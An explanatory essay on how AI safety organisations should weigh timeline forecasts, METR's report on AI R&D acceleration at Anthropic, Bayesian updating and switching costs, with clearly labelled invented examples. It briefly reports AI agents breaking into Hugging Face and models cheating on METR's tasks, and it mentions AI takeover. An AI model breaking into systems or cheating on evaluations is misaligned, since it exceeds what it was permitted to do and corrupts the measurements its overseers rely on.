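# When AI safety organisations should change strategy as evidence on timelines arrives

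## The choice an AI safety organisation faces

AI safety is a small field of research, policy work and philanthropy that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing very large-scale harm, including the loss of human control over AI systems. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a circle of nonprofits that mainly fear threats to humanity's survival has nearly monopolised the term "AI safety", and many premises of their arguments remain in dispute.

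AI safety organisations have to choose between work that is useful within a year or two and work that takes five years or more to show its value, such as training people or founding a research field. Which kind the world needs depends on when very powerful AI arrives, and nobody knows when that will be. Because evidence about the date keeps coming in, an organisation has to ask from time to time whether what it has learned since choosing its strategy is reason enough to change it.

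### What the organisations do

AI safety research groups look for ways to make AI systems behave as people intend, or to limit the damage when they do not. One of them, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

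Evaluators measure what AI systems can do and how fast they improve. Four researchers from the evaluator METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In November 2026 METR concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judging by scores on well-specified tests.

Policy groups draft rules for AI and press governments and companies to adopt them. Some of the field's money now also goes into elections, as Curi (2026) reported in October in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Career advisers such as 80,000 Hours help people decide what to study and where to work. Funders pay for much of the rest. *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025, across 226 grants, with $1 billion expected in 2026.

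### Timelines

A person's AI timelines are their probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), defines transformative AI as AI that brings civilisation-scale changes. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals conflicted with ours, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He picks this threshold because it matters most for planning, since people want their plans to produce results before that point and events are likely to disrupt any plan that matures afterwards.

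Other writers choose other thresholds, for instance the full automation of AI research, so one person's "2030" and another's may refer to different events.

A single year is a poor summary of such a distribution. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for short timelines. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked at 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord divides these probabilities by American presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the distribution. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI is broader, with a median of 2038 and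 an 80% interval from 3 years to 100.

### Work that suits short or long timelines

The clearest examples of work that helps quickly use people, techniques and institutions that already exist. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives the example of internal policy and governance work at AI developers, which can matter even if transformative AI is very near. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready to use today. Such plans are most valuable if there will be no time to invent better techniques.

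Some AI safety work takes years to do any good. A school student must finish a degree and learn the field before contributing, so Forethought rates outreach to high-school and college students as much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. Backing candidates for state or junior national office also suits the later dates, because they need years to reach positions of influence. Helping an AI safety community grow in China suits them too, partly because it takes a long time and partly because Chinese developers are more likely to be at the frontier by then.

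Slow-building work can grow very large when it has time. Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. When he first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord concedes that shorter-term options would beat most projects of this sort over a three-year horizon.

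Much work falls between these extremes. Delaney thinks US government policy work matters across nearly all timelines. Work for one timeline can have some use in another. Forethought points out that direct work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if there is more time. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Ord's essay *Broad timelines* expects work for short timelines to carry over to long ones better than the reverse.

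Forethought argues that some long-timeline work loses value if it is delayed, so not everyone should do short-timeline work now and leave the rest for later. For example, a field that takes ten years to mature will be ready in 2036 only if somebody starts it now.

*Enough about AI timelines*, a more sceptical post on the same forum, argues that most changes in timeline forecasts have no bearing on a strong intervention, and that a plan which every small change can upset was probably too fragile to begin with. This is a fair point about small changes, but it has less force when the change is large. An outreach programme for teenagers is a good idea if transformative AI is fifteen years away and close to useless if it is two.

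### Belief, strategy and timing

When new evidence arrives, an organisation has to decide what to believe about timelines, what to work on given that belief, and when to act on a change of belief. These three decisions are easy to treat as one.

An organisation has to judge from the evidence what to believe about timelines, and readers of the same evidence can differ, as they do over METR's report on Anthropic. Anthropic redacted the most important data, which it called proprietary, and Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much". Kokotajlo, by contrast, wrote that autumn that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own improvement, now seemed to be coming in 2027 after all.

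An organisation's choice of what to work on depends on more than its beliefs about timelines. One factor is a discount for delay. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from plan to real influence and that there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The other factor is leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if a given timeline turns out to be correct.

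*Timelines to what?*, a June 2026 post on Coefficient Giving's newsletter, illustrates the role of leverage with a worked example. Someone can take an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or spend two years on a master's degree first. The degree would make each later year 40% more valuable through 2036.

- If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the options tie: seven years of ordinary work against five years at 1.4.
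- The author then replaces the single date with a spread of when the important decisions about AI will fall. The figures come from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Over the years to 2036 the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree wins narrowly.
- Last comes leverage. Suppose that work counts three times as much if the decisions fall before 2029, because few other people will be working on the problem and it is clearer what to aim at, and a third as much if they fall after 2036. The shares become about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. Now the job wins by about 87 to 60.

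Between the last two steps, the best choice reverses even though the belief about dates stays the same. The author admits that the multipliers, which come from a crude reuse of a 2024 internal survey, are quite possibly "totally wrong". Forethought doubts that short timelines have such a general advantage. It thinks work to prevent an AI takeover has the most leverage on timelines of 2 to 10 years, with the shorter end best for people who can do direct work now and the longer end best for funders. On that view, a research group and a funder with the same beliefs about timelines should choose different work.

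The models below address the separate question of when to act. Staff at a group that has run a training programme for students for four years might come to think that transformative AI is probably near. They might agree that if they were starting today, they would do policy work with AI companies instead. That alone would not mean they should close the programme this month, because closing it would throw away relationships, skills and reputation. If they waited a few months, they might learn something useful, and the evidence for short timelines might look weaker.

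The next surprise may also suggest longer timelines. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to the field if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person who commented on his draft thought such a crash would probably mean that self-improving AI was much less imminent. Chen suspects that some large funders have much of their wealth tied to AI, so an organisation's timelines could lengthen in the same month that its budget shrinks.

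Waiting for certainty won't solve the problem either. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events arrive, and by then only the crudest responses will be left.

### An invented example

We can use a small example to compare rules for when to change strategy. The example and its figures are invented.

An organisation puts all its effort into one of two lines of work. Transformative AI arrives either in about three years (the short world) or in about fifteen (the long world). The table gives the value of one year of each kind of work, in arbitrary units.

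| Invented value of a year's work | Short world (about 3 years) | Long world (about 15 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick-payoff work | 10 | 4 |
| Slow-building work | 2 | 8 |

Changing strategy in either direction carries a one-time switching cost of 4, which represents lost output, departing staff, knowledge that no longer applies, and strained relations with funders.

Let *p* be the probability that the organisation assigns to the short world. The expected value of a year of quick-payoff work is 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 6*p*, and that of a year of slow-building work is 2*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 − 6*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 1/3, the break-even belief, above which quick-payoff work has the higher expected value.

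Suppose the organisation does slow-building work and holds *p* = 0.2. This work is worth 6.8 a year in expectation and quick-payoff work 5.2, so the organisation has no reason to switch. Then a run of striking results raises *p* to 0.5. Slow-building work is now worth 5 a year and quick-payoff work 7. Switching would gain 2 a year in expectation but lose 4 at once, so it would take two years to make up for the loss if *p* stays at 0.5.

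The table shares some features with the real choice. Both lines of work keep some value in the wrong world. Company policy work still does some good if AI is slow to arrive, and a training programme turns out a few useful people even in three years. Quick-payoff work keeps 40% of its value in the wrong world and slow-building work only 25%, which fits the view that work for short timelines carries over better. The table leaves out other features. Real timelines spread over decades, whereas the example has two dates. The value of real work also comes in lumps, often after years of nothing, and most organisations can split their effort between several projects.

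### Where the models come from

Only one family of models for this problem was built with AI safety in mind. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder that controls all the money for reducing AI risk. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on safety research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers and how much to save, to make a good outcome as likely as possible. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) extended the model to estimate what better knowledge of timelines would be worth to such a funder, and found that small changes of belief barely alter the best schedule. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a similar model. These models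 cover how fast to spend a budget, but not the choice facing a team that must give up one line of work to take on another.

An AI safety organisation deciding when to change strategy has to borrow methods from other fields. Statisticians developed sequential tests for judging, as data arrive one piece at a time, when there is enough to decide. Decision theory defines the value of information as the expected gain from choosing after seeing a piece of evidence rather than before. Economists who study investment have shown why a firm may do well to delay a step that it cannot cheaply undo, and why two firms with the same outlook may rightly act differently because they started from different positions. Finance offers rules for dividing a portfolio, and economists have also studied how crowds behave when everyone acts on the same signal.

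None of these tools was designed for AI safety organisations, and they fit loosely in places. A firm deciding whether to close a factory knows the current price of its product and what the factory earned last year, whereas an AI safety organisation sees ambiguous test results and can seldom measure what its own work was worth. The direction of an effect, such as a higher switching cost making it right to wait for stronger evidence, should therefore carry over better than any exact threshold.

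## How noisy the evidence on timelines is

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, publishes its timelines every few months and explains why they have changed. Its director, Kokotajlo, usually expects each milestone earlier than his co-author Eli Lifland does. Their record shows how far a careful forecast can move in a year.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still thought that was the single most likely year.

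The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point.

The dates then moved earlier again. The table shows the median date for an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August change comes from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which describes their timelines as only slightly shorter.

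| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) came out on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, and forecast a later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". A company reaches it when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. METR's report influenced them more than any other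 evidence. They published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

One quantity, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, moved the forecast years later in December and earlier again in November. The group's comparisons of events with its own scenario, *AI 2027*, changed about as much. In April it judged that events were going roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August 70–90% as fast. In November it calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

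Other forecasters revised their timelines differently. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the very fast progress he had thought possible that year had not happened. Ord noted in March 2026 that Kokotajlo's forecast for the automation of remote work had moved later since 2023, while that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had moved earlier. Erdil's median was still 2045.

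METR's report did not convince everyone to expect 2027 timelines either. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but by 22 November he thought people were updating too quickly (Tadepalli 2026, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*).

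### The spread within a single forecast

These are the dates by which the three August authors gave a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that an automated coder would exist, if development went as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

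All three used the same model, but each chose his own settings. Their 10% dates fall within five months of each other, while their 90% dates span forty years.

Lifland has remarked that longer timelines may also mean less confidence, and his own numbers fit this. His median is about two years later than Kokotajlo's, but his 80% interval covers 43 years and Kokotajlo's covers a little over three. Someone who distrusts a model that predicts a near date has to allow for the ways it could be wrong, and most of those lead to later dates because there is little room for earlier ones. Doubt alone therefore makes the median later. When a forecaster's date moves later, an organisation should ask whether the forecaster has seen signs of slow progress or has only come to trust a model less.

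Ord's distribution is deliberately broad, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He argues in Forethought's essay that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow range, since that would mean thinking it very unlikely that their peers see things more clearly. Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates supports him, as every distribution in it takes at least 50 years to go from a 10% to a 90% chance. For someone with a forecast like Ord's, a half-year shift in the median is very small.

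### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most influential recent evidence on timelines, and its errors are unusually well documented. METR's researchers drew on internal data and interviews with about 15 Anthropic staff, and reported that the pace of AI R&D there had doubled relative to the period between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of METR's team accepted that figure but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

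The main public measurement uses an index that Anthropic computes from many benchmark scores, modelled on one by Epoch AI. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only statistical error. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would be hard to tell from no change, to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had itself published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released.

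METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, did not explain the current acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. Tadepalli thinks a likely driver is the compute that researchers use for experiments.

METR said its estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, because other factors may have helped Anthropic's research, or because Anthropic's growth before late 2025 was unusually slow. It said the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has at times understated real-world effects. Outsiders cannot weigh these reasons themselves because of Anthropic's redactions.

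Staff estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such a survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up.

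However, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached a number similar to the polls' by a different method. She works at METR but had no part in the report. Progress in AI comes from training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, which brings her guess to about ten. Her result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally, and she calls it very uncertain.

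Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws the opposite lesson from other companies' data. It reports that the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released the same detail. His findings and METR's could both be correct, because they concern different companies and different kinds of task.

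### Why the forecasts moved

A forecast can change because a measurement was inaccurate, because the forecaster changed the model or the definition, or because something happened in the world. An organisation should react mainly to the last of these, but published updates usually mix all three.

Measurement error affects even the best-known series, METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. For one model it obtained three different values, depending on whether it counted runs in which the model cheated as successes, as failures or not at all, and it isn't obvious which is right.

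Errors in the level of such a series matter less than errors in its growth rate. If the horizon doubles every four months, overstating it by a quarter shifts a forecast by about five or six weeks. Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer history. If a milestone is ten doublings away, reaching it would take 3.7, 5.1 or 5.8 years at those rates, so the choice of period alone moves the date by about two years.

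Forecasts are just as sensitive to the estimated speed-up from AI assistance. In August Lifland and colleagues described a simple model in which the speed-up for programmers, minus one, doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo put today's speed-up at 2 times, the doubling time at five months and the required speed-up at 20 times. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. He could instead have started from the 1.04 to 1.2 found in an earlier METR study, which METR itself thought too low, or from the average of 4 in an Anthropic staff survey in April. With a starting value of 4, the same formula puts the automated coder around September 2027, and with 1.2, around May 2029.

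Changes in forecasting models and definitions explain another part of the movement. The shift of three to five years in December 2025 came from a new forecasting model. In April, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his doubling time of four months, which is around a third of the total shift in his median. The group had also switched to a new version of METR's task suite, on which the trend was faster.

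Some of the movement reflected new evidence. In April, newly tested models had continued the fast trend, and in November METR could include models that the public had not seen. Even so, the same evidence can support several conclusions. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to derive median dates for a superhuman AI researcher that ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method.

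A sudden jump can also have a temporary cause. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined the jump in benchmark scores with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. One possible explanation was that Anthropic had used more compute than the trend would suggest, in which case progress might slow again with later models. Another was that Anthropic had tuned the model to its own benchmarks.

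New evidence also matters less to people who already know most of what it shows. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi made only minor changes after METR's report, because Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks earlier, already included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5.

### Updating in odds

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. If the short world has probability *p*, its odds are *p* to 1 − *p*. To update, we multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation in the short world divided by its probability in the long one.

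Suppose the organisation in our invented example gets one reading of AI progress each quarter, either fast or slow. The reading is fast with probability 2/3 in the short world and 1/3 in the long world. A fast reading therefore doubles the odds of the short world, and a slow one halves them.

The organisation starts at *p* = 0.25, which is odds of 1 to 3. One fast reading makes the odds 2 to 3, so *p* = 0.40. A second makes them 4 to 3, so *p* = 0.57. If the first reading is slow instead, the odds fall to 1 to 6 and *p* to 0.14. A fast reading followed by a slow one returns *p* to 0.25.

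So a single fast reading is enough to move the organisation's belief past the break-even point of 1/3, and one slow reading brings it back. In the long world, two fast readings in a row occur one time in nine. An organisation that saw them would reason correctly but still wrongly believe that the short world was more likely than not.

Real evidence doesn't come with a known likelihood ratio, so we have to estimate how probable it would have been in the other world. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discussed a staff survey in which employees said AI had made them four times as productive. Its author would have radically shortened his timelines if this were true, but he thought it very unlikely. The evidence was only that employees said so. If enthusiastic employees would say so with probability 0.8 in the short world and 0.6 in the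 long one (both numbers invented), the likelihood ratio is 4/3, and *p* rises from 0.25 to only 0.31.

Tadepalli points out that many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon automate AI research. They doubt that this would quickly lead to AI that beats experts at everything, because progress in other fields needs data that is slow to collect. METR's report is about the automation of AI research, so on this view it gives them little reason to change their timelines.

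An estimate that a forecaster thought very unlikely also calls for some suspicion. Lifland and colleagues worked out that METR's report implied an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. One of their methods was to keep only the model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which is a legitimate way to update if the estimate is right. But suppose that METR would report such a speed-up with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.1 if it were not (invented numbers again). Starting from 4%, the odds rise from 1:24 to 1:3, so the chance that the speed-up is real is 25%. Someone who had thought the speed-up likely beforehand would end up with a much higher probability. A low starting probability may instead mean that the model was bad, and Lifland and colleagues looked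 for flaws in theirs without reaching firm conclusions.

Finally, the organisation should not count the same evidence twice. Cotra's post, the AI Futures Project's update and thezvi's commentary all rest largely on METR's report. In the example, counting three commentaries on one fast reading as three separate readings would raise *p* from 0.25 to 0.73 instead of 0.40.

### Which way the next change will go

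A forecaster who expects to believe in shorter timelines next quarter should believe in shorter timelines now, because their current belief should already reflect whatever they can predict about the coming evidence. In probability theory, a person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its likelihood.

We can check this in the example. At *p* = 0.25 the chance of a fast reading is 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 5/12, which would raise *p* by 0.15. The chance of a slow reading is 7/12, which would lower it by about 0.107. Multiplying each change by its probability gives +0.0625 and −0.0625, so the expected change is zero. The organisation will lower *p* more often than it raises it, but the increases will be larger.

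Someone who gives a 10% chance to transformative AI next year will, nine times out of ten, reach the end of the year without it and push their median back a little. A sensible forecaster should therefore usually see a run of small delays. Such a run is only weak evidence that their earlier dates were too soon. The expected change in their probability for any given date should be zero, but that average includes the rare year in which transformative AI arrives.

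Large changes in one direction are more suspicious. Ord reproduces a graph in which the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5 within five years. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, had greatly underestimated progress. AI experts and Todd himself had also underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies had been somewhat too optimistic.

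Anyone who finds that they keep erring in the same direction should make the full correction now. thezvi argues that many who changed their minds after METR's report should have done so months earlier. Todd's result is weaker evidence for such a correction than the number of forecasters suggests, because they were all predicting the same 18 months. If progress happened to be quick in that period, nearly all of their forecasts would have been too slow. The AI Futures Project erred the other way for part of that period, since its scenario predicted faster progress than actually occurred until the autumn.

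### Movement and certainty

Changes in belief should, on average, reduce uncertainty. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) turned this into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 0.5 and zero when one is sure. For someone who updates by Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

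To prove this, let *q* be tomorrow's probability. Since *q* averages *p*, the average of (*q* − *p*)² is the average of *q*² minus *p*². The average fall in uncertainty is *p* − *p*² minus the average of *q* − *q*², which also equals the average of *q*² minus *p*². In the example, a reading at *p* = 0.25 produces expected movement of 0.016 and lowers expected uncertainty by the same amount, from 0.1875 to 0.1714.

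If an organisation starts at 0.25, its total movement up to the day it knows the answer should average 0.1875. An organisation that switches between 0.25 and 0.40 every quarter for two years makes eight changes, and their squares add up to 0.18. That is almost all the movement a Bayesian would expect before the question is settled, yet the organisation is as uncertain as when it began. Too much movement suggests that people overreact to news, and too little suggests that they underreact.

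One such history does not prove that the organisation updated incorrectly. In our example, readings that alternate between fast and slow for eight quarters would produce these swings even if every update were correct, though this particular sequence has a probability of only about 1 in 400. A correct update can also increase uncertainty, as when two fast readings raise *p* from 0.25 to 0.57. The equality holds on average, so the test needs many beliefs, preferably about questions that have since been settled.

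Timelines offer only one such question, and it will be settled too late to be useful. An organisation can still run the test on shorter-term forecasts that affect its timelines, such as the benchmark scores it expects in six months. If these forecasts move far more than their uncertainty falls, it has reason to give less weight to its next change of view on timelines.

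## The cost of changing too early and the cost of changing too late

An organisation that updates its beliefs correctly will still sometimes pick the wrong strategy, because noisy evidence leaves it unsure when transformative AI will arrive. It may switch to work that produces results quickly when transformative AI is fifteen years away, or continue with work that produces results slowly when it has only three years. These mistakes are seldom equally harmful, and their relative harm determines how probable short timelines must be before a change makes sense.

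### The break-even belief

An organisation has changed too early if it does quick-payoff work in the long world. In our invented example, it then produces 4 units a year when slow-building work would have produced 8, so it loses 4 units a year. It has changed too late if it is still doing slow-building work in the short world, where it produces 2 units a year when quick-payoff work could have produced 10, so it loses 8 units a year.

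Call the cost of being early *E* and the cost of being late *L*. Quick-payoff work incurs *E* with probability 1 − *p*, and slow-building work incurs *L* with probability *p*. The expected costs are equal when (1 − *p*)*E* = *pL*, which gives

*p* = *E* / (*E* + *L*).

This is the break-even belief. In the example it is 4/(4 + 8) = 1/3, which matches the figure we got by comparing the value of the two kinds of work. Quick-payoff work is better once the odds of the short world exceed *E* to *L*, here 1 to 2. An organisation at *p* = 0.25 has odds of 1 to 3, so it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1.5 to prefer quick-payoff work.

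An organisation should therefore sometimes prepare for a world that it thinks unlikely. At *p* = 0.4, the expected cost is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 a year for quick-payoff work and 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 a year for slow-building work. Quick-payoff work is the better choice, even though the organisation will probably turn out to have moved too early. Having moved too early wouldn't by itself show that the organisation decided badly.

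The break-even belief depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It would be 1/2 if the costs were equal, and 1/6 if changing too late cost five times as much as changing too early.

*L* covers only what the organisation's own work would have changed, so the severity of an AI catastrophe does not by itself justify an enormous *L*. A team of ten that works on the wrong thing loses only the small reduction in risk it could have achieved. A catastrophe could also happen in the long world, where slow-building work would have done more to prevent it, so the size of the catastrophe raises *E* as well as *L*.

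### What each error costs in practice

Moving early uses up money. An organisation that spends its reserves on a two-year push has little left if the third year passes quietly.

Changing too early can also mean abandoning work that nobody else will do. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from August 2026, Ord gives the example of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose team is looking for a way to build AI with much stronger assurance that it will behave as intended. Ord imagines that governments one day become willing to sign a treaty delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If Bengio's team has a credible alternative by then, governments can delay and still expect to get the technology's benefits later. Without one, they may think delay means giving up those benefits for good, and accept the risk instead.

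Credibility suffers when a named year passes without the predicted event. Ord warned in his essay on broad timelines that most people think they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened once the named year arrives. He expected some of this in 2027, because so many media outlets had reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. In *AI #194*, written after METR's report on Anthropic, thezvi similarly expects some people to call those who warned about 2027 "discredited" if nothing dramatic happens that year, and to use this to dismiss all concern about AI safety.

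thezvi thinks forecasters should lose some credibility in that case, but only about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others were 99% sure of Clinton. We can work out a comparable loss with invented numbers. Suppose a bold forecaster gave a 40% chance to transformative AI in 2027 and a cautious one gave 2%. A quiet year had a probability of 0.6 according to the bold forecaster and 0.98 according to the cautious one, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.6. Someone who had trusted them equally should now give the bold forecaster 38% of their trust instead of 50%.

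Real audiences may be less forgiving, and some critics think the warnings have already done damage. Marcus, a long-standing sceptic of AI hype, argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026) that predictions of imminent AGI had been badly wrong, had given AI companies free publicity and had helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to the nation's survival. He wrote before the rapid progress of the summer and autumn, so his verdict on accuracy looks weaker now. His complaint about publicity doesn't depend on whether the dates were wrong, but he offers it as only part of the explanation for the government's behaviour.

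An organisation can avoid some of this harm by changing its work without announcing a year. Ord also advises people who take long timelines seriously to be slower to compromise their values to please whoever now runs governments and companies, because the influence they gain may be worthless after a change of government or market leader.

Changing strategy too late mainly harms projects whose value comes at the end. If transformative AI arrives when a degree, book or training programme is nearly finished, the project will have used most of its budget and achieved almost nothing.

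Ord compares the two errors to mistakes a town beside a volcano could make when experts disagree on whether it will erupt within a year or in ten years or more. If the town has one year, it can't build earthworks to divert the lava and needs an evacuation plan. If it has ten, it could build the earthworks, and would waste that time if it only planned an evacuation.

After the November forecasts, thezvi wrote that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 timeline allows, and also bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. Few single projects could avoid both faults. A training programme for students won't produce results by 2027, and an emergency plan for 2027 may be useless in 2035. His test works better when applied to an organisation's whole set of projects.

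Different groups seem prone to different errors. Ord told 80,000 Hours that some of his friends and colleagues had become overconfident about short timelines, but that governments were making the bigger mistake by giving that possibility far too little attention.

### The argument for putting short timelines first

Some people in AI safety think that uncertainty about timelines is itself a reason to begin with short-timeline work. Their argument has three premises:

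- Nobody can postpone work for the short world, because in a few years it will be too late.
- People can postpone work for the long world, because if transformative AI is far away there will still be time.
- Short-timeline work keeps much of its value if timelines turn out to be long.

If all this is true, organisations should do short-timeline work now and turn to long-timeline work later, if there is a later.

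Delaney describes part of this argument as option value. He thinks that as evidence about the pace of AI arrives, moving from short-timeline work to long-timeline work is easier than the reverse, because longer timelines leave time to plan a new strategy. Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion in a comment on Ord's essay, which according to 80,000 Hours received the most votes on several forums. He agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He thinks work aimed at them has more leverage, and he expects it to transfer well and do little harm if AI takes longer.

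The argument in the example depends heavily on the organisation being able to change back. Suppose first that it had to choose one line of work for good.

- In the short world, three years of quick-payoff work produce 30 units and three years of slow-building work produce 6, so being late costs 24.
- In the long world, fifteen years of quick-payoff work produce 60 and fifteen years of slow-building work produce 120, so being early costs 60.
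- The break-even belief is 60/(60 + 24), or about 0.71.

Now suppose the organisation can do quick-payoff work for three years and then change to slow-building work if transformative AI hasn't arrived. In the long world it produces 12 units in the first three years and 96 in the other twelve, a total of 108, compared with 120 from slow-building work throughout. Changing too early therefore loses only 12 units, and the break-even belief falls to 12/(12 + 24) = 1/3. This calculation leaves out the switching cost and assumes that slow-building work is just as productive after a three-year delay.

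### Who can do useful short-timeline work

If transformative AI is three years away, the work that helps must happen within three years. But not every organisation or person can do such work well.

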